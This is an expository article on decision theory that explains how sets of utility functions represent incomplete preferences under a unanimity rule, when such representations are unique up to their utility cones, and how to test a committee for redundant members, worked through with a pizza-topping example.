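# Non-uniqueness of the utility functions that represent an incomplete preference

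## Incomplete preferences and the committee that represents them

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when it leaves some pair of options unranked, meaning it considers neither option better and does not consider them equally good. A single utility function, which gives each outcome one number, cannot describe such an agent, because two numbers are either equal or one of them is larger. A set of utility functions can describe the agent, which then accepts a change exactly when no function in the set gives the result a lower number, much like a committee whose decisions must be unanimous. But several sets can describe the same agent equally well. The choice among them is a technical detail if the functions are only bookkeeping, but it matters which set is right if the functions are real parts of the agent, subagents with their own goals, as some writers believe.

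### Unranked is different from equal

The basic relation is weak preference, "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. The agent is indifferent when each is at least as good as the other. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Without this axiom, a pair can be unranked, meaning that neither option is at least as good as the other. An incomplete preference must still be reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C).

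Whether anyone has such preferences depends partly on what a preference is. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, since an agent facing two options has to take one. Completeness seems much less certain if preferences are judgements about what is better. The encyclopedia's example compares two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is doubtful that an agent must have a view on that. Gaps in a preference can also have different causes, though the mathematics treats them all alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that further reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close.

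From outside, an unranked pair can look just like indifference, because the agent shows no strict preference in either case. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. If an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, it will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh, since any improvement, however small, is enough to end indifference. The agent may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg might well change nothing. If so, the agent was not indifferent between the egg and the album. It might still pick one arbitrarily if it had to choose, but an arbitrary pick is no evidence of indifference.

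This small-improvement test relies on transitivity. If the agent ranked the egg and the album equally, then the egg plus a dollar, being better than the egg, would also be better than the album. It isn't, so the agent doesn't rank them equally. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) proved in *Small amendment arguments* that this inference is valid exactly when anything strictly preferred to one of two equally ranked options is also strictly preferred to the other. Real people can fail that condition because they don't notice small differences. Take someone who dislikes sugar in coffee and tries three cups, each a little sweeter than the last. This drinker may find the middle cup as good as either of the others and still prefer the first to the third. The test would then wrongly indicate that the drinker's preferences are incomplete. This problem does not arise for preferences that are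 transitive by definition.

### What a complete preference determines

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then some utility function ranks the lotteries by expected utility exactly as the agent does.

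The utility function that represents a complete preference over lotteries is unique once a zero and a unit are chosen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If the agent finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam instead has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The second function is four times the first, plus one. Any two functions that represent the same complete preference are related by such a positive affine rescaling, in which one function is multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added.

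The zero and the unit are conventions, so the numbers do not support comparisons between people. Two travellers can share the ranking above, including the 3/4, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### The unanimity rule

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person might not always be able to say which of two things they prefer. They remarked that giving up completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop the idea. Aumann (1962) built the first such theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He looked for a single function that gives a higher number to the option the agent strictly prefers and equal numbers to options between which the agent is indifferent. The preference cannot be recovered from this function, because the function gives every option a number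 and so ranks even pairs that the agent does not, such as the egg and the album.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the gap by using a whole set of functions. Call the set a committee and each function in it a member. The unanimity rule says that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when every member gives p at least as much expected utility as q. In symbols, with U for the committee and x running over the outcomes:

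Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

A committee is a multi-utility representation of a preference if it reproduces that preference exactly under this rule. The agent strictly prefers p to q when at least one member assigns p a higher value than q and no member assigns it a lower one. The agent is indifferent when each member assigns p and q equal values. The pair is unranked when one member assigns p the higher value and another assigns q the higher value. None of these conditions compares values across members, so multiplying a single member by ten doesn't change the agent's preferences.

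The preferences that have a committee are those that satisfy two axioms besides reflexivity and transitivity. One of these, independence, requires that if p is at least as good as q, then for any third lottery r and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r. Any preference that a committee represents satisfies independence, because mixing in r adds the same amount to both sides of each member's comparison.

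People do not always obey the independence axiom. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share becomes a 66% chance of nothing, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. No committee of expected-utility functions, of any size, can represent these preferences.

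Suppose one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second. The continuity axiom, as stated in the 2002 draft of the paper by Dubra and colleagues, requires that p be at least as good as q. This rules out absolute priority, as when a diner cares about mushrooms above everything and uses pepperoni only to break ties. The diner prefers any positive chance of a mushroom pizza, however small, with a plain pizza otherwise, to a certain pepperoni pizza. As that chance shrinks to zero, the lottery approaches a certain plain pizza, which the diner likes less than the pepperoni, so the diner's preferences violate continuity.

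*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) states that, when the number of outcomes is finite, a preference meets all four of these conditions if and only if some committee represents it. It also states that such a preference is complete if and only if a committee with one member can represent it.

### A committee that orders pizza

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers a pizza with any topping to a plain one, and both toppings to either alone, but has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth interprets the missing preference to mean that an agent holding either single-topping pizza won't trade it for the other. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. The post represents the agent as a committee of two, one member who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms,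 each regardless of what else is on the pizza. It also suggests that human minds work somewhat like this.

Wentworth compares only pizzas received with certainty and leaves uncertainty as an open problem. Extending the example to lotteries requires numerical utilities. Let each member value plain at 0, both toppings at 1, pepperoni at t and mushroom at 1 − t, where t is between 0 and 1 inclusive. Because the values of plain and both are fixed, a member's utilities can't be rescaled. Its t therefore describes it fully, and members with different values of t have different preferences. Wentworth's pair, with t = 0 and t = 1, is the committee {0, 1}. The table gives the utilities for these two members and a third with t = 0.3, including the expected utilities of three lotteries.

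| Option | Member 0 | Member 0.3 | Member 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss: both or plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss: pepperoni or mushroom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% pepperoni, 10% both | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1 |

We first consider the committee {0, 1}, which leaves out the middle column. Member 0 assigns 0 to pepperoni and 1 to both toppings, while member 1 assigns 1 to each, so the agent strictly prefers both toppings to pepperoni. The agent also strictly prefers both toppings to mushroom, because member 1's value is higher and member 0's is the same. Each single topping beats plain for the same reason, since one member's value is higher and the other's is equal. Member 0 assigns 0 to pepperoni and 1 to mushroom, and member 1 does the reverse, so the agent does not rank these two.

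The small-improvement test gives the same result. A 90% chance of pepperoni with a 10% chance of both toppings is strictly better than plain pepperoni, yet it is still unranked against mushroom, because member 0 values the gamble at only 0.1 and mushroom at 1. The same agent can also have ties. It is indifferent between the two coin tosses, since each is worth 0.5 to every member, and a slight improvement breaks the tie. If the chance of both toppings in the first toss rises to 51%, that toss is worth 0.51 to every member, so the agent strictly prefers it.

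The example also shows where the holiday method fails. To measure pepperoni on the scale from plain to both toppings, we would need a lottery, with chance c of both toppings and plain otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as pepperoni. That lottery is worth c to each member, while pepperoni is worth 0 to member 0 and 1 to member 1, so the two options are unranked for every c strictly between 0 and 1. Pepperoni is better than the lottery at c = 0 and worse at c = 1, so no value of c gives a tie. The encyclopedia's textbook version of continuity requires such a tie for any option that lies between two others, so the committee violates that version, although it satisfies the version with limits.

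Adding the third member, the one at 0.3, changes no preference over the pizzas or over any gamble among them. A new member can't create a ranking, because unanimity then requires one more member to agree. It could remove one if some change lowered the new member's expected utility without lowering that of member 0 or member 1. But on all four pizzas, the value for member 0.3 is 0.7 times the value for member 0 plus 0.3 times the value for member 1. For example, pepperoni gets 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and mushroom gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Expected utilities are weighted sums of these values, so the same equation holds for every lottery. A change that lowers neither of the first two members' expected utilities therefore can't lower the third's.

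The new member differs from both of the old ones. If it replaces member 1, the resulting committee {0, 0.3} ranks mushroom above pepperoni, since both of its members do. It is also not obviously the member to leave out. Member 0 assigns the same utility to mushroom and to both toppings, although the agent strictly prefers both toppings. Member 0.3, taken alone, assigns higher utility wherever the agent strictly prefers and equal utility wherever the agent is indifferent, as Aumann required of a utility function. Yet the committees {0, 1} and {0, 0.3, 1} agree on every pair of lotteries, so the agent's choices among pizzas, certain or risky, cannot show which members the agent has.

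## What the uniqueness theorem says preferences determine

Member 0.3 can join the committee {0, 1} without changing any preference because its utilities are a weighted sum of the other members' utilities. Dubra and colleagues proved that if two committees represent the same preference, every member of one is either a weighted sum of members of the other plus a constant, or a limit of such functions. So preferences determine a set of utility functions, called the utility cone, even when they don't determine which functions in it are the members.

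### The two theorems

To build the utility cone of a committee U, multiply members by any non-negative numbers and add the results. Write cone(U) for the set of all functions that arise in this way. Then add every possible constant to each of them, and include the limits of sequences of such functions. In symbols, with "cl" for the step that includes the limits:

⟨U⟩ = cl(cone(U) + constants).

The result is a closed convex cone, meaning it contains its limit points, all non-negative multiples of its elements, and the sum of any two elements.

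The representation theorem applies when the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as any finite set or the set of all sums of money from $0 to $100. A preference over lotteries on such outcomes satisfies independence and continuity if and only if some closed convex set of continuous utility functions represents it under the unanimity rule. The uniqueness theorem applies to committees of bounded continuous functions, even when the outcome space isn't compact. Two such committees U and V represent the same preference if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. The cone ⟨U⟩ itself represents the preference and contains every other committee that does.

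In the pizza example, the cone of {0, 1} contains every function that meets two conditions. Neither single topping has lower utility than plain, and the utilities of plain and both toppings add up to the same total as those of pepperoni and mushroom. Constant functions belong to every utility cone, but they never rule out a change because they give all lotteries the same utility. Any other function in the cone becomes a member with t between 0 and 1 once we rescale it to give plain 0 and both toppings 1. For the committee {1/3, 2/3}, the same rescaling gives only values of t from 1/3 to 2/3, so by the theorem the two committees give different preferences over some pair of lotteries.

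Limits make a difference only for infinite committees. With finitely many members, the weighted sums plus constants already form a closed set. *Supplement to "Caution and Reference Effects"* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) uses this fact in one of its proofs. An example of an infinite committee is the set of all members with t strictly between 0 and 1. No weighted sum of them equals member 1, but members 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach it. A change that all of those accept can't lower member 1's expected utility, so member 1 belongs in the cone.

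A set of utility functions can contain all its limits while the set of its weighted sums does not. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes. One function has the values −1, 1, 0 and 0, and the others are all the functions with values 1, a, b and −1 − a − b for which a² + b² is at most 1. If a change from one lottery to another doesn't lower the expected value of any of these functions, it doesn't lower that of the function with values 1, −1, 1 and −1 either. But this last function is only a limit of sums of the others with nonnegative weights, and no such sum equals it, even with a constant added.

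### The improvement cone

When there are finitely many outcomes, the theorems reduce to the geometry of two cones. The first, the improvement cone K, consists of changes in probability. Moving from lottery q to lottery p changes the probability of each outcome x by p(x) − q(x), and these changes add up to zero across outcomes. K contains every difference p − q for which p is at least as good as q, along with all non-negative multiples of these differences. Aumann had already recognized the importance of this set in 1962.

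Passing from the preference to K loses no information, because the agent's verdict on a change doesn't depend on where the change starts. Replacing a plain pizza with a pepperoni one moves 100 percentage points of probability from plain to pepperoni. Replacing a coin toss between plain and both toppings with a coin toss between pepperoni and both toppings moves 50 points the same way. An agent who accepts the first replacement must accept the second, because under independence, mixing the same outcome into both sides preserves the preference.

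The reverse inference, from the half-sized change to the full one, takes more work. Dubra and colleagues credit it to Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*. Suppose that ½p + ½r is at least as good as ½q + ½r. Mix p into both sides with weight 1/3, and independence gives

⅔p + ⅓r is at least as good as ⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r.

Mixing q into the original comparison instead, again with weight 1/3, gives

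⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r is at least as good as ⅔q + ⅓r.

By transitivity, ⅔p + ⅓r is at least as good as ⅔q + ⅓r, so the weight on p and q has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Repeating the argument raises it to 4/5, 8/9, 16/17 and so on. The mixtures approach p and q, so by continuity p is at least as good as q. The same steps work from any positive starting weight.

It follows that only the direction of a change matters. Suppose r is at least as good as s, and p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive λ. Then p + λs = q + λr, and dividing by 1 + λ gives the lottery (p + λs)/(1 + λ) = (q + λr)/(1 + λ). By independence, this lottery is at least as good as (q + λs)/(1 + λ), so p is at least as good as q by the cancellation argument. Hence p is at least as good as q exactly when p − q belongs to K.

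K is convex because, by independence and transitivity, an agent who accepts two changes also accepts an even mixture of them. K is closed because of continuity, but the proof has to deal with the fact that a sequence of changes λ(p − q) could converge while the multipliers λ grow without limit. Cancelling the probability that p and q share before choosing λ prevents this, because once the two lotteries have no outcome in common, the size of the change bounds λ.

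### From improvements to utilities

The second cone, called the dual of K, consists of the utility functions that never count an improvement as a loss:

K* = {u : Σ k(x)u(x) ≥ 0 for every k in K}.

By definition, every function in K* gives p at least as much expected utility as q whenever p is at least as good as q. For K* to represent the preference, it must also contain a function that gives p less expected utility than q whenever p is not at least as good as q. In that case p − q lies outside K. Because K is a closed convex cone, some flat surface through the origin separates the two, with K on one side (or touching the surface) and p − q strictly on the other. The surface is described by one coefficient for each outcome, and these coefficients define a utility function. This function gives every improvement in K a value of at least zero and gives p − q a negative value, so it belongs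 to K* and gives p less expected utility than q. This completes the proof of the representation theorem for finitely many outcomes.

Each cone determines the other. K* is the dual of K, and K consists of exactly the changes that do not lower expected utility under any function in K*. For the finite case, Danan and colleagues state that the preference has only one such K, and that a convex committee U represents the preference exactly when ⟨U⟩ = K*. As K grows, K* shrinks, because each additional improvement is one more inequality that the utilities must satisfy. If an agent is indifferent among all lotteries, K contains every change and K* contains only the constant functions, whereas if an agent ranks no two different lotteries, K contains only the zero change and K* contains every utility function.

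### A pair of lotteries that exposes an outsider

The proof of the uniqueness theorem uses a separating surface again, this time in the space of utilities. Suppose U and V represent the same preference but ⟨V⟩ contains a function v that ⟨U⟩ doesn't. Since ⟨U⟩ is a closed convex cone, there are numbers μ(x), one for each outcome x, such that Σ μ(x)u(x) is at least zero for every u in ⟨U⟩ but Σ μ(x)v(x) is negative.

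The list μ is a multiple of the difference between two lotteries. All constants, positive and negative, belong to ⟨U⟩, and none of them may give μ a negative value, so the numbers μ(x) must add up to zero. The positive entries therefore add up to some number c, and the negative entries to −c. Dividing the positive entries by c gives a lottery p, and dividing the negative entries by −c gives a lottery q. Every function in U gives p at least as much expected utility as q, but v gives p less. Since ⟨V⟩ represents the same preference as V, the sets U and V rank this pair differently, which contradicts the assumption.

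For the committee {1/3, 2/3} and the outsider v with t = 1, who cares only about pepperoni, we need a change that has non-negative value for both members but negative value for v. If we add 2/3 to the probability of mushroom and take 1/3 each from pepperoni and plain, the change has value ⅔(1 − t) − ⅓t = ⅔ − t. This is 1/3 for the first member, zero for the second and −1/3 for v. Here c is 2/3, so p gives a mushroom pizza for certain and q is a coin toss between pepperoni and plain.

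| Option | Member 1/3 | Member 2/3 | Outsider, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coin toss: pepperoni or plain | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The committee strictly prefers the mushroom pizza, since one member gains and the other is unaffected. If the outsider joined, the committee would no longer rank the two options.

The same pair rules out every t above 2/3, because 2/3 − t is then negative. Swapping the two toppings rules out every t below 1/3. The agent is also indifferent between a coin toss between both toppings and plain and a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom, so any function in the cone must satisfy the sum condition given earlier. With plain at 0, the two strict preferences require that mushroom and pepperoni each be worth at least half as much as the other. The functions that meet all three requirements are exactly those in the cone of {1/3, 2/3}. Three comparisons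 are therefore enough to determine the agent's attitude to every pair of lotteries over the four pizzas.

An observer who knew these comparisons could rule out a member who cares only about pepperoni from any committee representing this agent. But the observer couldn't infer that every utility function consistent with the comparisons is a member. Member 1/2 lies inside the cone and would veto nothing that the committee accepts, yet the committee need not include it. Adding, dropping or rescaling members can leave the cone unchanged.

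### Complete preferences as a single ray

The cone is narrowest when the preference is complete. A single function u then represents the preference, and the cone contains only the functions au + b, where a is at least zero and b is any constant. Any other function v that represents the same preference on its own must be in this cone, so v = au + b. Unless the agent is indifferent among all lotteries, v isn't constant, so a is positive. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern result that utility is unique up to positive affine rescaling.

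In the holiday example, the utilities are listed in the order Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff. With Amsterdam fixed at zero, every function in the cone lies on the ray from the origin through (0, 3/4, 1). In the pizza example, with plain fixed at zero, the cone of {0, 1} is a flat wedge between two rays, one for each member of the set.

Completeness has this effect because an agent with a complete preference accepts, for any change, either the change or its reverse. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, the improvement cone K therefore fills exactly half of the space of possible changes, and only one direction of utility is compatible with a half-space. A complete preference can still have a committee of several members, but they are all rescalings of one function, apart from any constants, so no two of them rank a pair of options in opposite orders.

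### Infinitely many outcomes

A committee's existence is harder to guarantee when there are infinitely many outcomes. Shapley and Baucells worked with mixture spaces, such as the set of lotteries, in which any two elements can be combined in any proportions. Their existence theorem requires the improvement cone to be "proper", meaning that some improvement in K remains an improvement after a small enough step in any direction that the cone spans. This condition always holds when the space has finitely many dimensions. Dubra and colleagues objected that in other cases it was hard to say what requirement on preferences would guarantee it. They also pointed out that the functions in the resulting committee might not take the form of expected utilities.

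McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, answered the first objection. One improvement dominates another if subtracting the second from some multiple of the first still leaves an improvement. A preference is proper exactly when a single improvement dominates all the others. McCarthy and colleagues showed that a much weaker condition is enough. There only needs to be a countable list of improvements such that, for every improvement, the list contains one that dominates it. Their theorem also requires independence and mixture continuity. Mixture continuity means that if every mixture of x and y that gives x some weight is strictly better than z, then y is at least as good as z.

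Every preference with a committee satisfies mixture continuity. If the space has finitely or countably many dimensions, every preference that satisfies mixture continuity and independence has a committee. But every space with uncountably many dimensions has some preference that satisfies both conditions and has no committee. The lotteries in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues form such a space whenever there are infinitely many outcomes, so the theorem's continuity axiom can't be weakened to mixture continuity.

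Dubra and colleagues left open a related question about lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from an infinite set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that if the set is countable, every preference that satisfies independence and a sequential form of continuity has a committee. For every uncountable set, some preference satisfies the same axioms but has no committee.

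Uniqueness holds much more generally. McCarthy and colleagues proved it for every mixture space, with no condition on dimension or domination. Two committees represent the same preference exactly when their cones are the same once constants and limits are included. The members here are functions that value each mixture at the weighted average of the values of its parts, and the largest committee contains all such functions that never give the better of two options a lower value. Leonetti traced existence and uniqueness to the same source. Given independence, a committee exists exactly when the improvement cone is closed in the appropriate sense, and the duality of the two cones then makes ⟨U⟩ unique.

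The largest committee depends on which functions are eligible. With a stronger continuity axiom, Leonetti obtained a committee of bounded utilities only, and ⟨U⟩ is then unique among sets of bounded functions. Unbounded functions may also agree with every preference the agent has, and admitting them would enlarge the cone.

### A cone without lotteries

All of these results rely on independence, which restricts how the agent treats mixtures. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) constructs a cone using only rankings of options that involve no risk. It starts with a ledger of whole-number counts of options, such as two of a minus three of b. Giving up a to get b is the entry b − a. Adding up the trades that the agent accepts gives a cone of favourable trades, which contains b − a exactly when a chain of accepted trades leads from a to b. Aryal then treats equally ranked options as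 identical, cancels any cycles of strict preference and allows fractional counts.

The dual of this cone consists of the functions that give every favourable trade a value of at least zero. With finitely many options, the agent ranks b at least as high as a exactly when every function in the dual cone gives b a value at least as high as a's. Aryal regards this dual cone, rather than any one function in it, as the agent's utility.

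The theorist uses the sums in the ledger, but the agent never has to evaluate them. The sums therefore don't restrict utilities beyond what the ranking requires, and the dual cone contains every function that never gives the better of two options a lower number. Aryal's own treatment of lexicographic preferences conflicts with this. For an agent that uses the second of two goods only to break ties, the paper describes the dual cone as all functions αx₁ + βx₂ with α positive and β at least zero. But if β is positive, the value of such a function falls when a tiny gain in the first good comes with a large loss of the second, and the agent accepts that trade. The description also omits functions that belong in the cone, such as x₁³.

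For the pizzas, the dual cone contains a function that gives plain 0, pepperoni 0.9, mushroom 0.8 and both toppings 1. No cone from the lottery version of the example contains that function, because its values for pepperoni and mushroom add up to 1.7 instead of 1. The committees {0, 1} and {1/3, 2/3} also have the same dual cone in Aryal's construction, since they rank the four certain pizzas the same way. But {1/3, 2/3} prefers the mushroom pizza to a coin toss between pepperoni and plain, while {0, 1} leaves that pair unranked.

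## Changing the committee without changing its preferences

By the uniqueness theorem, any change to a committee is harmless if it leaves the utility cone intact. For committees with finitely many members, a few simple changes cover every case, and the pizza example shows why each of them is harmless. Member t's expected utility for a pizza lottery depends on only two numbers: the chance a that the pizza has pepperoni on it and the chance b that it has mushrooms on it. A pizza with both toppings counts towards both chances, so

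expected utility for member t = ta + (1 − t)b.

A coin toss between both toppings and plain has a = b = 0.5, for example, and every member values it at 0.5.

### Changes to one member

Adding a constant to a member's utilities adds the same constant to the expected utility of every lottery, because probabilities add up to 1. Member 0.3 values a mushroom pizza at 0.7 and the coin toss between a pizza with both toppings and a plain one at 0.5, so it vetoes trading the mushroom pizza for the toss. If we add 5 to all its utilities, the two values become 5.7 and 5.5. The trade would still lower its expected utility by 0.2, so it still vetoes the trade.

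We can also multiply one member's utilities by a positive number and leave the other members unchanged, since the unanimity rule doesn't depend on comparisons of utility across members. This rescaling can matter if we add the members' utilities together. In the committee {0, 1}, pepperoni and mushroom each have a total utility of 1, but if we multiply member 0's utilities by ten, the totals become 1 for pepperoni and 10 for mushroom. An agent that maximised the total would go from being indifferent to preferring mushroom, whereas the committee leaves the pair unranked either way. The committee's preferences therefore can't show whether the member who prefers mushroom has the stronger preference.

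The multiplier must be positive. Multiplying by zero would turn the member into a constant function, which never vetoes anything, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse its ranking.

Dubra and colleagues use this freedom to construct a utility function of the kind Aumann wanted. They take a list of members that comes arbitrarily close to every member of the committee, and scale down the nth member until none of its values exceeds 1/2ⁿ in size. The scaled-down list represents the same preference, and its members are small enough to have a finite sum even if the list is infinite. That sum is the function they need, but other multipliers would give a different sum, which might reverse the order of the agent's unranked pairs.

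### Adding and removing members

Listing member 0 twice doesn't change the committee's preferences, because the copy vetoes exactly the changes that the original vetoes. A copy can be hard to recognise when its numbers differ from the original's. For example, a function that gives plain and pepperoni 2 and gives mushroom and both toppings 5 is member 0 multiplied by three, plus two. Under majority rule, a committee of member 0, this copy and member 1 would choose mushroom over pepperoni by two votes to one, but under unanimity the pair stays unranked. The number of members with a given attitude therefore doesn't measure how strongly the agent holds it.

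We can also add any positive mixture of existing members, meaning a sum of their utilities with positive weights, just as member 0.3 could join {0, 1}. Karni and Vierø (2022) rely on this in *Comparative Incompleteness* when they assume, without loss of generality, that their sets of utility functions are convex. Making {0, 1} convex adds every member with t between 0 and 1, so a committee of two and a committee of infinitely many represent the same agent.

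A committee therefore has no meaningful average member. An equal mixture of members 0 and 1 is member 0.5. If we first multiply member 0 by ten, the equal mixture gives plain 0, pepperoni 0.5, mushroom 5 and both toppings 5.5, which is member 1/11 in different units. Other multipliers can give member t for any t strictly between 0 and 1.

Adding a weighted sum of existing members can change the committee's preferences if any weight is negative. For example, twice member 2/3 minus member 1/3 is member 1, and adding member 1 to the committee {1/3, 2/3} changes the committee's preferences.

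Removing a redundant member reverses one of these additions. In {0.2, 0.5, 0.9}, member 0.5 is 4/7 of member 0.2 plus 3/7 of member 0.9, so it can go. The same happens to every member in the middle of a pizza committee. If a change shifts the two chances by Δa and Δb, it is worth tΔa + (1 − t)Δb to member t. This is a straight line in t, so if it is at least zero at the smallest t and at the largest, it is at least zero everywhere between them. Only the smallest and largest t matter. (If a committee has no smallest or largest t, the limits take their place.)

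Redundancy depends on who else is on the committee. In the committee with the disguised copy, member 0 and its copy are each redundant as long as the other stays. Removing both would leave only member 1, and the agent would then prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Redundancy therefore has to be checked again after each removal.

### A test for redundancy

For larger committees a computer can do the checking. Suppose the other members are u₁ to uₙ and we want to know whether u is redundant. The task is to find weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative, and a constant c of either sign such that

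u(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c for every outcome x.

This is a linear program, meaning that all its conditions are linear equations or inequalities, and standard software solves such problems quickly. If a solution exists, u is redundant. For example, testing member 1/2 against {1/3, 2/3} gives one equation for each pizza. The equation for plain gives c = 0, the one for both toppings makes the weights add up to 1, and the one for pepperoni then makes each weight 1/2. These values also satisfy the equation for mushroom, so member 1/2 is redundant.

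If no solution exists, Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, yields a list of numbers μ(x) like the one in the proof of the uniqueness theorem. These numbers give a pair of lotteries p and q such that the expected utility of p is at least as high as that of q for every other member of the committee, but lower for u. So the test always produces either a way to build u from the others or a pair of lotteries that the committee would rank differently without u.

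The function that gives plain 0, pepperoni 0.9, mushroom 0.8 and both toppings 1 is not a weighted sum of the functions in {0, 1}. Pepperoni requires a weight of 0.9 on member 1 and mushroom requires a weight of 0.8 on member 0, but both toppings requires the two weights to add up to 1. The new function also ranks some lotteries differently from the members. It values a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom at 0.85 and a coin toss between a pizza with both toppings and a plain one at 0.5, while members 0 and 1 are indifferent because each values both tosses at 0.5.

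We can also search for the objection directly, by finding the largest drop in expected utility under u among all moves from a lottery q to a lottery p that the other members accept. If the largest drop is zero, u is redundant. In the example it is 0.35. This version is useful when the utilities come from measurements, because a small error can make a redundant member fail the exact test. If we record member 0.3's utility for mushroom as 0.71 instead of 0.7, no weights on members 0 and 1 will reproduce that member's utility function. But the largest drop is only 0.005, on a scale where plain is 0 and both toppings is 1, which suggests that the objection may be due to the error.

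### Comparing two committees

We can use the same test to check whether two finite committees represent the same preference, by testing each member of each committee against the whole of the other. If every test succeeds, the preferences are the same. If any test fails, it gives a pair of lotteries that the committees rank differently. The table shows a committee of three, A, B and C, that represents the same preference as {1/3, 2/3}.

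| Pizza | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both toppings | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Subtracting 2 from A and dividing by 3 gives member 1/3, and adding 1 to B and dividing by 6 gives member 2/3. C is redundant because it equals (5/3)A + (5/6)B − 5/2.

The test also explains why the simple changes are enough. If two finite committees have the same preferences, each member of the second is a mixture of members of the first, plus a constant, so we can add every member of the second to the first. The original members are likewise mixtures of the new ones, plus constants, so we can remove them, which leaves the second committee.

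### Redundant objectives in optimisation

Operations researchers study a closely related problem, linear multi-objective optimisation, in which one chooses the values of some variables to optimise several linear objectives at once. A solution is efficient if no other feasible solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A committee gives rise to a problem of this kind, in which the variables are probabilities and the objectives are the members' expected utilities.

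Since Gal and Leberling's *Redundant objective functions in linear vector maximum problems and their determination* (1977), researchers in this field have looked for objectives they can drop without changing the set of efficient solutions, because computing time grows rapidly with the number of objectives. An objective can always be dropped if it is a non-negative combination of the others. *Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming* (Löhne and Zillmann, 2025) gives an example that shows why the weights can't be negative. The task is to minimise −x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁, x₂ and a third variable each range from 0 to 1. These objectives always add up to zero, so lowering one means raising another, and every feasible point is efficient. Although x₁ − x₂ is a combination of the other two objectives with negative weights, dropping it leaves only the points with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 efficient.

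Malinowska and Torres (2007), in *A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions*, turned the search into a computer program that first checks whether an objective is a non-negative combination of the others. One of their examples has four objectives to maximise: x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁, 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ − x₂. The program can drop 2x₁ + x₂ at once, because it equals ⅓(x₁ + 3x₂) + 5/9(3x₁). The last objective, −3x₁ − x₂, is not such a combination, and whether it matters depends on the feasible set. If x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from 0 to 1, dropping it changes the efficient solutions. If they are non-negative and must add up to 1, dropping it changes nothing, which the program establishes four steps later.

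In the second case x₁ and x₂ behave like the probabilities of two outcomes, and the committee test applies directly. When x₁ + x₂ = 1, the objective −3x₁ − x₂ equals (x₁ + 3x₂) − 4, which is another objective plus a constant, and the test permits adding a constant.

But removing a member can change the committee's preferences without changing its efficient solutions. If all four pizzas are available, the only efficient choice for {1/3, 2/3} is both toppings for certain, and either member alone would choose the same. Either member could therefore be removed without changing the choice, even though neither is redundant. If the pizza with both toppings is unavailable, pepperoni and mushroom are both efficient for the committee, but member 1/3 alone would choose mushroom. Löhne and Zillmann describe the same effect in a problem with four objectives. Three of them are dispensable one at a time,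 but two of those three are not dispensable together, and adding one constraint makes one of the three essential.

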